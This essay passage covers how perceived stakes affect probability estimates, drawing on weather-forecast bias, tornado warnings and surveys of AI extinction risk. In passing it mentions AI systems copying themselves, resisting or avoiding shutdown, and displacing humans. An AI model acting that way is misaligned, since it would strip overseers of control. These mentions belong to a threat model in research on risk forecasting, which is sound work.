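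Someone who receives a "red" hint and has no other information should put the probability of red at 43%. If both errors carry the same penalty, they should still guess blue. If the penalty for missing red is twice the penalty for wrongly guessing red, the threshold for guessing red falls to one third, and they should guess red while still believing that blue is more likely. People did guess red more often when the penalty for missing it was higher.

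The experimenters also tried to influence belief. They told some participants "we will punish you" for a wrong guess in the red state, instead of saying that their income would fall. This wording was meant to trigger a suspected human tendency to see hostile agents everywhere, but it had no detectable effect on guesses. The wording may have been too weak, so the result doesn't rule out biased beliefs. Still, the experiment does show people becoming more cautious for an ordinary reason that doesn't require a distorted belief.

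The apple experiments are harder to dismiss in this way because they asked for a probability, but people may still have stated a probability above their credence. Harris thinks it more likely that the credence itself shifts, and cites a 1999 experiment by Bottom and Paese in which pairs of people haggled over a used truck. Each side wrote down the worst price they thought the other would accept. These guesses leaned in the guesser's own favour, even though the other side never saw them and there was no one to impress. When participants later learned the true limits, some kept to their own guess and decided the other person was lying.

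That is decent evidence that stakes can influence private belief, but it concerns hopeful predictions about prices. Nobody seems to have settled whether stakes also influence beliefs about disasters. The forecasters' answers suggest that people often shift their estimates without intending to mislead. Deliberate exaggeration is different, because the advocate knows that their real estimate is lower.

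### Hope, stakes and neglect

If people inflated the probability of anything they cared about, good outcomes should seem more likely too. Weber expected this, reasoning that optimism can help bring about a good outcome. Harris disagrees, reasoning that failing to expect a windfall does no harm. In four experiments with the same kind of display, Harris found no effect of desirability.

Other research on *wishful thinking*, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it, is also mixed. Football fans bet on their own teams, but this may be because they spend more time thinking about them. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found the effect in only 30% of about 1,300 probability judgements and called it "elusive". In older experiments, people who would win money by drawing a marked card tended to guess that they would draw it. Later work by Windschitl and colleagues suggests that these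 guesses are a poor guide to belief, because people knew they were being optimistic and kept a realistic probability in mind.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a different mechanism, in which high stakes excite people and they mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. This would raise estimates for both very good and very bad outcomes. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, couldn't reproduce the results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Their findings count against the idea that stakes inflate probabilities in general, but don't rule out Weber's narrower explanation.

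People can also demand too much protection from a risk without overestimating its probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) argues that when a prospect is frightening enough, people stop attending to how likely it is and exaggerate the benefits of preventing it. This is *probability neglect*, and Cheney's doctrine adopted it as policy. Someone might, for example, pay as much to remove a 1% risk of a disaster as a 10% risk of the same disaster. Telling them that the risk is really 1% would then change very little, because their decision didn't depend on the probability.

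Neglecting probability doesn't always make people more cautious. In three laboratory experiments and a field study, Barron and Yechiam (2009, *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*) found that people could overestimate how often a rare event happens and still choose as if it hardly mattered. Part of the reason is that just after an event happens, people tend to judge it less likely to happen next time but act as if it were more likely. Similarly, Qin's participants overestimated the chance of a tornado but took shelter too rarely. How cautiously people act is therefore an unreliable guide to how likely they think an event is.

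### The missing AI experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied how bad an AI outcome would be while keeping its probability fixed. Surveys that ask about extinction and about lesser harms don't do this, since those are different events with different probabilities.

Estimates of AI catastrophe have the features that, in existing research, seem to encourage a severity effect: the outcome is as bad as possible, people can still act, and there is no grid of coloured cells to constrain a guess. That could raise the estimates. But someone who thinks a needless pause would kill millions of people by delaying medicines has a reason to estimate lower. The effect also can't easily explain why one researcher says 20% and another says 2%, because both are judging the same outcome, unless they differ in how bad they think it is to underestimate the risk compared with overestimating it.

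An experimenter could tell participants that a model has failed a safety test and that 10% of models that fail it later malfunction. Some participants would read that a malfunction shuts down a payment system for a day, and others that it kills thousands of people. Half of each group would learn that the developer can still cancel the release, and half that the model is already running and can't be recalled. Everyone would then estimate the chance that this model malfunctions, either in a warning to the developer or in private, where they would be paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. They would also say how likely a malfunction must be before they would cancel a release. If severity raised only the estimates in the warnings, people would be adjusting what they report. If it also raised the private estimates, it would be changing what they believe. If it only lowered the threshold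 for cancelling, it would be changing how much risk they accept but not how likely they think a malfunction is.

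## What happens when weather forecasters overstate the risk on purpose?

Weather forecasters publish probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained, so their records can be used to check how caution affects their forecasts. The Weather Channel, a US television network and website, overstated small chances of rain several times over. Most tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service turn out to be false alarms because it issues them even when the probability of a tornado is low. It can do this without overstating that probability.

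### A 20% chance of rain

For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim recorded the chances of rain given on the channel's website from November 2004 to January 2006. They compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations with measurements from nearby weather stations. The forecasts covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and were made up to nine days ahead.

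The channel's most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, which it gave 4,930 times. It rained 5.5% of those times. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were mostly well calibrated, so viewers could trust a forecast of 60%. The channel overstated the chance of rain more in the warmer half of the year, when its average same-day forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time. In the cooler half, the figures were 21% and 18%.

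If a forecaster reports a 5.5% chance of rain as 20%, a house painter who postpones jobs when the chance is above 10% would lose work needlessly. An orchardist with a threshold of 5% would protect the trees with either forecast.

A painter who knew about the bias could correct for it, but the correction varies a good deal by region and by how far ahead the forecast is. For forecasts one day ahead in the warm season, the University of Texas at Austin's *What's the chance of rain?* converts the channel's 20% to 7% in the western United States. For the central region, it converts 20% to 12% one day ahead and to 22% six days ahead. A painter there who had learned to distrust a 20% forecast for tomorrow would therefore be wrong to distrust the same number six days ahead.

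### How deliberate was it?

Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting elections, wrote about this "wet bias" in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces an extract in which he explains that people don't mind when a forecast of rain turns into a nice day, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecast had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

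The asymmetric loss Rose described was the channel's. A viewer who cancels a picnic on a dry day also loses something, but doesn't complain about it. The bias therefore protected the channel from blame without necessarily protecting viewers from rain.

Bickel and Kim give a more innocent explanation. The channel's meteorologists edited descriptions rather than probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then changed the underlying figures as little as possible to fit the new description. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. A footnote in an earlier version of their paper shows that this account of the procedure also came from Rose, who designed software for the channel. His two explanations are compatible, because a company that benefits from a bias has little reason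 to fix the software that causes it.

If a forecaster treated a miss as a fixed number of times worse than a false alarm, they would multiply the odds of rain by that number in every forecast. Turning 5.5% into 20% takes a multiplier of about 4.3, which would also turn 19% into 50% and 26% into 60%. But the channel's same-day forecasts of 50% and 60% were about right, so its forecasters can't have been applying the same caution to every forecast. Perhaps they raised only the low numbers, since forecasters get blamed when they give a low number and it rains. University of Georgia Extension's *Probability of precipitation graphic* repeats hearsay that the channel posted 20% whenever there was any chance of rain, but the software could have produced much the same pattern.

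The channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 50%. According to Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), it thought people would take 50% as a sign that the forecaster didn't know. The channel changed such forecasts to 40% or 60%, according to another extract from Silver's article in Sharp's *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012). A 50% forecast would have been a strong statement, since it rained in only about a fifth of the periods that Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked.

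Rose's remark is good evidence that someone senior knew about the wet bias and thought it was good for business. It is much weaker evidence that meteorologists knowingly raised each forecast. Some may have been like the Southeast Asian forecasters in the 2024 study, who gave higher likelihoods for severe weather even though most thought they shouldn't.

### Whether the bias lasted

The 2011 comparison used 12.8 million forecasts from the Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and the company CustomWeather, for 734 US weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. By then the channel's next-day forecasts were on average about 3 percentage points too high in the cool season and less than 1 point too high in the warm season. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low on average. But an earlier analysis by Bickel and colleagues of the first year of this period found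 that next-day forecasts of 20% and below were still badly calibrated.

The National Weather Service, which has no advertisers to please, instead understated the chance of rain. In the warm season, its forecasts for three days ahead gave an average chance of 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Part of the gap comes from its website, which usually left out chances of 10% or less, so Bickel and colleagues had to count them as zero. Its forecasts were still better than the channel's. By the Brier score, its next-day forecasts in the cool season were 47% better than always giving the average chance of rain, while the channel's were 42% better.

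ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* (2020) shows that the wet bias had disappeared in forecasts from 2015 to 2018 for 1,108 locations around the world. When the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained 37% of the time. For the other four providers, it rained 34% to 38% of the time.

ForecastWatch's figures don't establish that the channel had overcorrected, because ForecastWatch counted rain at any time in a 24-hour day, whereas the earlier studies counted only rain in the 12 hours that the channel's forecasts covered. In the 2008–10 data, rain fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods but 31% of full days. The studies also differ in their locations and in how many days ahead the forecasts were made. Still, ForecastWatch would have been unlikely to get these figures if the channel had been inflating its low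 forecasts as it did in 2005.

### Why most tornado warnings are false alarms

A tornado warning is an instruction to take shelter and doesn't imply that a tornado is more likely than not. In signal detection theory, the forecaster's criterion is how threatening a storm must look before they issue a warning.

Suppose forecasters watch 1,400 storms and judge the chance of a tornado perfectly. The chance is 60% for 100 of the storms, 20% for another 300 and 3% for the remaining 1,000, so we should expect 150 tornadoes. The results depend on the lowest chance at which the forecasters warn:

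| Lowest chance that leads to a warning | Warnings | Tornadoes with a warning | Warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 of 150 | 40% |
| 20% | 400 | 120 of 150 | 70% |
| 3% | 1,400 | 150 of 150 | 89% |

Lowering the threshold from 60% to 20% catches 60 more tornadoes and adds 240 false alarms, or four for each extra tornado. That is worthwhile if missing a tornado is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and most people would agree that it is. Lowering the threshold again to 3% adds about 32 false alarms for each extra tornado, which is harder to justify.

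The last column is the *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate on an ROC curve, which is the share of harmless storms that trigger a warning. At the 20% threshold, the ratio is 70% but the rate is only 22%, because forecasters issue no warning for most harmless storms.

These made-up results are fairly close to what the Weather Service aims for. Its current goals are a false-alarm ratio of at most 71% and a detection rate of at least 72%, according to an official evaluation, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). Over the 12 years the evaluation covers, starting in fiscal year 2011, the Service met its false-alarm goal in 9 years but consistently fell short on detection. If the goals were similar throughout,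 around seven in ten warnings were false, and tornadoes were on the ground without a warning more than a quarter of the time. Graham (2026) counts 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, so a ratio of 71% would mean about 2,140 false alarms that year.

To calculate the detection rate, the Weather Service divides each tornado's path into one-minute segments, works out what share of them a warning covered, and averages the shares across tornadoes. A tornado that lasts 20 minutes and has a warning for only the last 10 therefore counts as half detected. Every tornado has equal weight in the average, although about 1,170 of the roughly 1,400 each year do only light to moderate damage and about 44 are severe or worse.

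NOAA, which runs the Weather Service, calls the detection rate "accuracy" in *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. The name is misleading because forecasters could score 100% by keeping the whole country under a permanent warning. In 2005, when the Weather Service was missing its false-alarm target, NOAA explained that with existing technology and methods, higher "accuracy" brought more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media had said in surveys that they could tolerate more false alarms in return for earlier warnings and better detection.

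Forecasters have also made their criterion for issuing warnings stricter. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Harold Brooks and James Correia used signal detection theory to study three decades of warnings. In 2012, the Weather Service shortened its standard warnings and apparently began to emphasise avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm ratio fell, but so did detection and the average time between a warning and the tornado. A stricter criterion would have these effects even if forecasters were as good as ever at recognising dangerous storms. The Weather Service is now close to its false-alarm limit but short of its detection goal, and it is unlikely to meet both without better evidence about which storms will produce tornadoes.

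### Do people stop listening?

A low criterion for issuing warnings saves lives only if people still take shelter. Suppose forecasters detect 60% of tornadoes and half the people in danger respond, so 30% are protected. If a lower criterion raises detection to 72% but the extra false alarms cut the response to 40%, only about 29% are protected. Researchers have found this *cry-wolf effect* hard to measure.

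*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after controlling for other differences between the tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer to avoid false alarms, because the effects of detection and false alarms on casualties were about the same size.

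Their study doesn't show what people did when they heard the warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues came closer in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), by surveying people about how they had responded to actual warnings. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. Yet a county's actual ratio didn't predict what its residents thought it was. People also disagreed about what a false alarm is, so a tornado that missed their town might be a false alarm to one person and a narrow escape to another.

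In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues matched a large regional survey with records of warnings and tornadoes, and did find that people's views of the warning system's accuracy partly reflected its actual record where they lived. People who thought the system less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. False alarms and missed tornadoes both damaged perceptions of accuracy, so an agency can't protect its credibility just by warning less.

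JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. Perhaps people who pay close attention to tornadoes both notice more false alarms and take more care.

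In a laboratory experiment reported in Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the experimenters varied its share of false alarms between groups. People made worse decisions when the share was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, leading people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

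### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different outcomes, deaths and stated intentions, so an effect could appear in one without appearing in the other. Someone may say in a survey that they would shelter and then go outside to look at the sky, or may ignore most warnings but run to the basement when they hear the tornado.

The Weather Service has also changed the area its warnings cover. Until October 2007, it warned whole counties, so a warning might concern a storm at the far end of the county. All the tornadoes in Simmons and Sutter's study came from that period. The Weather Service now warns a smaller area along the storm's likely path. False alarms may damage trust less when people can see a dangerous storm overhead, even if it never produces a tornado.

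Comparing counties is also risky because those with many false alarms may differ in other ways. For example, their residents may rarely see a tornado and so have had less practice at sheltering from one. Simmons and Sutter controlled for many differences, but they couldn't assign false alarms to counties at random, as LeClerc and Joslyn did with their participants. However, LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw every false alarm and quickly learned the outcome, while real residents may sleep through a warning or never hear whether a tornado touched down.

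Most of these results would fit a modest cry-wolf effect that grows when false alarms become very common. Such an effect would be hard to detect among counties with similar false-alarm ratios, and it would give forecasters a reason not to keep lowering their threshold for issuing warnings. But a false-alarm ratio of 70% clearly hasn't made Americans ignore tornado warnings altogether.

Yohei Sawada and colleagues simulated a town whose trust in flood warnings falls after false alarms (*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness and the efficiency of flood early warning systems*, 2022). They found that forecasters should take trust into account when choosing a warning threshold, and that doing so matters more as forecasts improve. Their model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so its results aren't evidence that they do.

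### The snowstorm of March 2017

On Monday 13 March 2017, the Weather Service was warning of a blizzard in north-eastern US cities and expected well over a foot of snow in New York. That afternoon, new computer forecasts predicted much less snow. Forecasters from several cities discussed them on a conference call and decided to keep the high totals and the blizzard warnings. Greg Carbin, a senior Weather Service forecaster, told the Associated Press they did this "out of extreme caution". They were also worried that a sudden change would confuse people.

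The next day, sleet mixed with the snow, and New York's Central Park got less than 8 inches. The city had closed its schools and shut the above-ground parts of its subway. Farther inland, the storm was as bad as feared, and parts of upstate New York got more than two feet of snow.

Keeping the warnings was defensible. A blizzard warning depends on wind and visibility as well as snow, the new forecasts could have been wrong, and people who had relaxed on Monday night might not have heard a fresh warning on Tuesday morning. Keeping the high snow totals is harder to defend, because the totals were presented as what the forecasters expected, and the forecasters now expected less. They could have said that the city would probably get much less snow, stated the probability that the original forecast would still come true, and asked people to stay prepared.

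The Weather Service had made a similar mistake in the opposite direction twenty years earlier. In April 1997, it predicted that the Red River would rise to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. According to Silver's article, as Curry reproduces it, the usual error in such forecasts implied about a 35% chance of water coming over the levees. The forecasters stressed only the 49-foot prediction because they feared the public would lose confidence in them if they admitted uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. A 35% chance of flooding would have given the city good reason to add sandbags.

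People may also mind a changed forecast less than forecasters fear. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn had participants use snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust, but revising a forecast increased it slightly. The participants were only playing a game, so travellers who have already cancelled a flight because of a forecast may be less forgiving. Even so, the result gives forecasters little reason to keep a number they no longer believe.

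### What does not carry over to AI

Bickel and Kim could discover the wet bias because they could check each forecast against whether it rained. They didn't need thousands of forecasts, since rain on only 5 or 6 of 100 days with a stated 20% chance is very hard to explain as bad luck. Researchers could then publish corrections, and the channel could change its software. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked against a record of outcomes, so nobody could discover in this way that someone had raised a credence of 5.5% to 20% to be safe.

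False alarms about AI are also harder to recognise. A tornado warning typically expires within an hour, and people can see whether a tornado came. Five years without a disaster wouldn't show that a warning about the next 75 years was false, though listeners may treat it as if it did. A warning about AI may also lead developers to prevent the disaster, which would make a correct warning look just like a false alarm. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado forms.

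The balance between false alarms and missed disasters is also different for AI. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, so seven false alarms in ten warnings may be acceptable if forecasters catch more tornadoes. People would give up far more by stopping AI development for years, and missing a catastrophe could be far worse than missing a tornado. The Weather Service's false-alarm ratio therefore doesn't indicate how many false alarms about AI would be acceptable, and surveys of people who shelter from tornadoes can't show how governments would respond after a few expensive false alarms.

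## What do published estimates of AI extinction risk measure?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from about 0.1% to more than 20%. The forecasters disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions. Some estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while others estimated the chance of a disaster that most people would survive, or set no deadline.

### Who answered what

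In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

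The question has no deadline. It covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher could answer 30% while believing that everyone would survive if machines took control. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%. At least half of these researchers gave lower estimates and so should reject it, but someone who used the mean would accept it.

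The figures of 3% and 0.38% given earlier come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it and recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they argued with each other for months and could earn money by persuading others.

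The tournament's question was narrower than Grace's. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. When they estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the experts' median rose to 12% and the superforecasters' to 2%, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in 80,000 Hours' *#200*, a 2024 podcast interview.

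These experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

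Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said policymakers and the public had begun to give the danger more attention. That is a good reason to change a probability estimate, since the risk depends on how careful people will be.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within a five-year period. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Those figures rose to 1% and 10% on the assumption that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

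| Estimate | Outcome | By when | Median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | over 10% of people die | 2100 | experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | worried 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
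| Expert panel, 2026 | over 10% of people die | 2100 | experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The experts' 10% in 2026 assumes rapid progress, so it is not directly comparable with their 12% in 2022. To get an overall estimate from the panel, we would need to know how likely its members think each scenario is. In an earlier wave, the institute instead asked them what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" fitted best. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected. A panellist who was sure that rapid progress would not happen could have given the same answer by expecting about a quarter of colleagues to choose "rapid" wrongly.

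"Catastrophe" can also mean something far milder. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a financial loss of \$100 billion was enough to qualify. In the panel's ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do \$100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts. So superforecasters are willing to predict that AI will do serious harm, but they doubt that it will kill nearly everyone this century.

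### A 600,000-fold difference

The tournament's organisers also questioned 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the organisers gave example probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

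Most of these people probably had no particular number in mind. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers, and 1% may feel like a way of saying "hardly any chance". But a list of examples that runs down to 1 in 10 million, the chance that a random newborn becomes US president, suggests that very low answers are expected. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. A good test, proposed by readers of the institute's announcement, would be to give one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

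An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter. A 600-fold shift would turn the experts' 3% into 0.005%.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) explains that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. One remedy under discussion was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Another was to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities.

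Changing the event or the deadline can also narrow a disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's 20% was about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. The worried group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

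Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. They disagree largely about timing, which the estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't show on their own.

### What track records can tell us

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Across that question and three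 other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. All four surprises went in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, but they were not independent because faster-than-expected progress in language models caused them all. The experts' forecasts were also wrong, but by a smaller margin.

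That is a weak reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction risk. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. More importantly, participants' forecasting accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of extinction risk.

A year earlier, Karger had expected that the results would not favour one side, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made nearly the same short-run forecasts. Participants disagreed instead about what capable AI would lead to. For example, experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%.

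Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

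Forecasters have responded to their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, which repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050. So if superforecasters are still less worried than experts, doubts about AI's abilities can no longer explain much of the difference.

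### The answers of language models

In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Answers from newer models were closer together than those from older models.

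*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published polls. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Training on similar texts could produce the same number 241 times without adding any evidence to what the texts already contained, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be if 241 experts had reached 10% independently.

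Two results are harder to explain as models repeating published figures. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer gave similar estimates but higher upper limits. Kauk doesn't take these results as a sign that the models understand the danger, and suggests testing whether their estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, the models' 10% shouldn't count as an independent estimate. The figure could also make the next human survey less informative if respondents have already heard it from a chatbot.

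### Disagreements about facts and about values

Different probability estimates should reflect disagreement about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested whether they do, using interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their premises clashed. A clash counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

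In 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, and only 11.1% about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

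The participants in the adversarial collaboration differed in much the same way. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Research could settle some of these disputes, but eight weeks of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

However, the 11.1% may be too low for policy debates. Podcast guests mostly argue about whether AI is dangerous, and values matter less to that question than to whether AI should be banned. Anna and Ben, who reviewed AI models in an earlier example, would have agreed if an interviewer had asked only how likely the model was to be dangerous. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Their method is designed to recover unstated premises, but it may well miss some.

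### Have the stakes leaked into the numbers?

Some of the tournament's results look suspicious. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that supports their view when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

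That is a plausible account of bias, but the stakes may not be what causes it. An honest forecaster who expected AI to be harmless until it surpassed humans would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. Sceptics can be just as sure that no one will prove them wrong before 2100.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the ratio was about eight. Much of the gap on AI may therefore not be specific to AI. The experts might see the world as more fragile, be more afraid of missing a disaster, or avoid giving very small numbers.

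The severity effect was three to five percentage points in the apple experiments where it appeared. If it were as large for rare events, which nobody has shown, it could account for the whole difference between 0.38% and 3%, but only a small part of the difference between 0.12% and 20%.

A better survey could ask respondents how much worse they think it is to miss a catastrophe than to raise a false alarm, and separately ask for the probability of each step towards extinction, such as AI systems gaining the ability to resist shutdown. If respondents who consider misses worse give similar probabilities to other respondents for the steps but a higher one for extinction, the stakes have probably influenced their extinction estimates. The survey could also tell a random half of respondents that a government will use their answers. Both halves would have the same evidence about AI, so any difference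 between them would have to come from how they expected their answers to be used.

### Are the estimates any use to governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these estimates no weight. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify any particular estimate of the risk from AI.

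Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on the forecaster's judgement. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. But no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to count, and there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record gives almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

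To show this, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first has a better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

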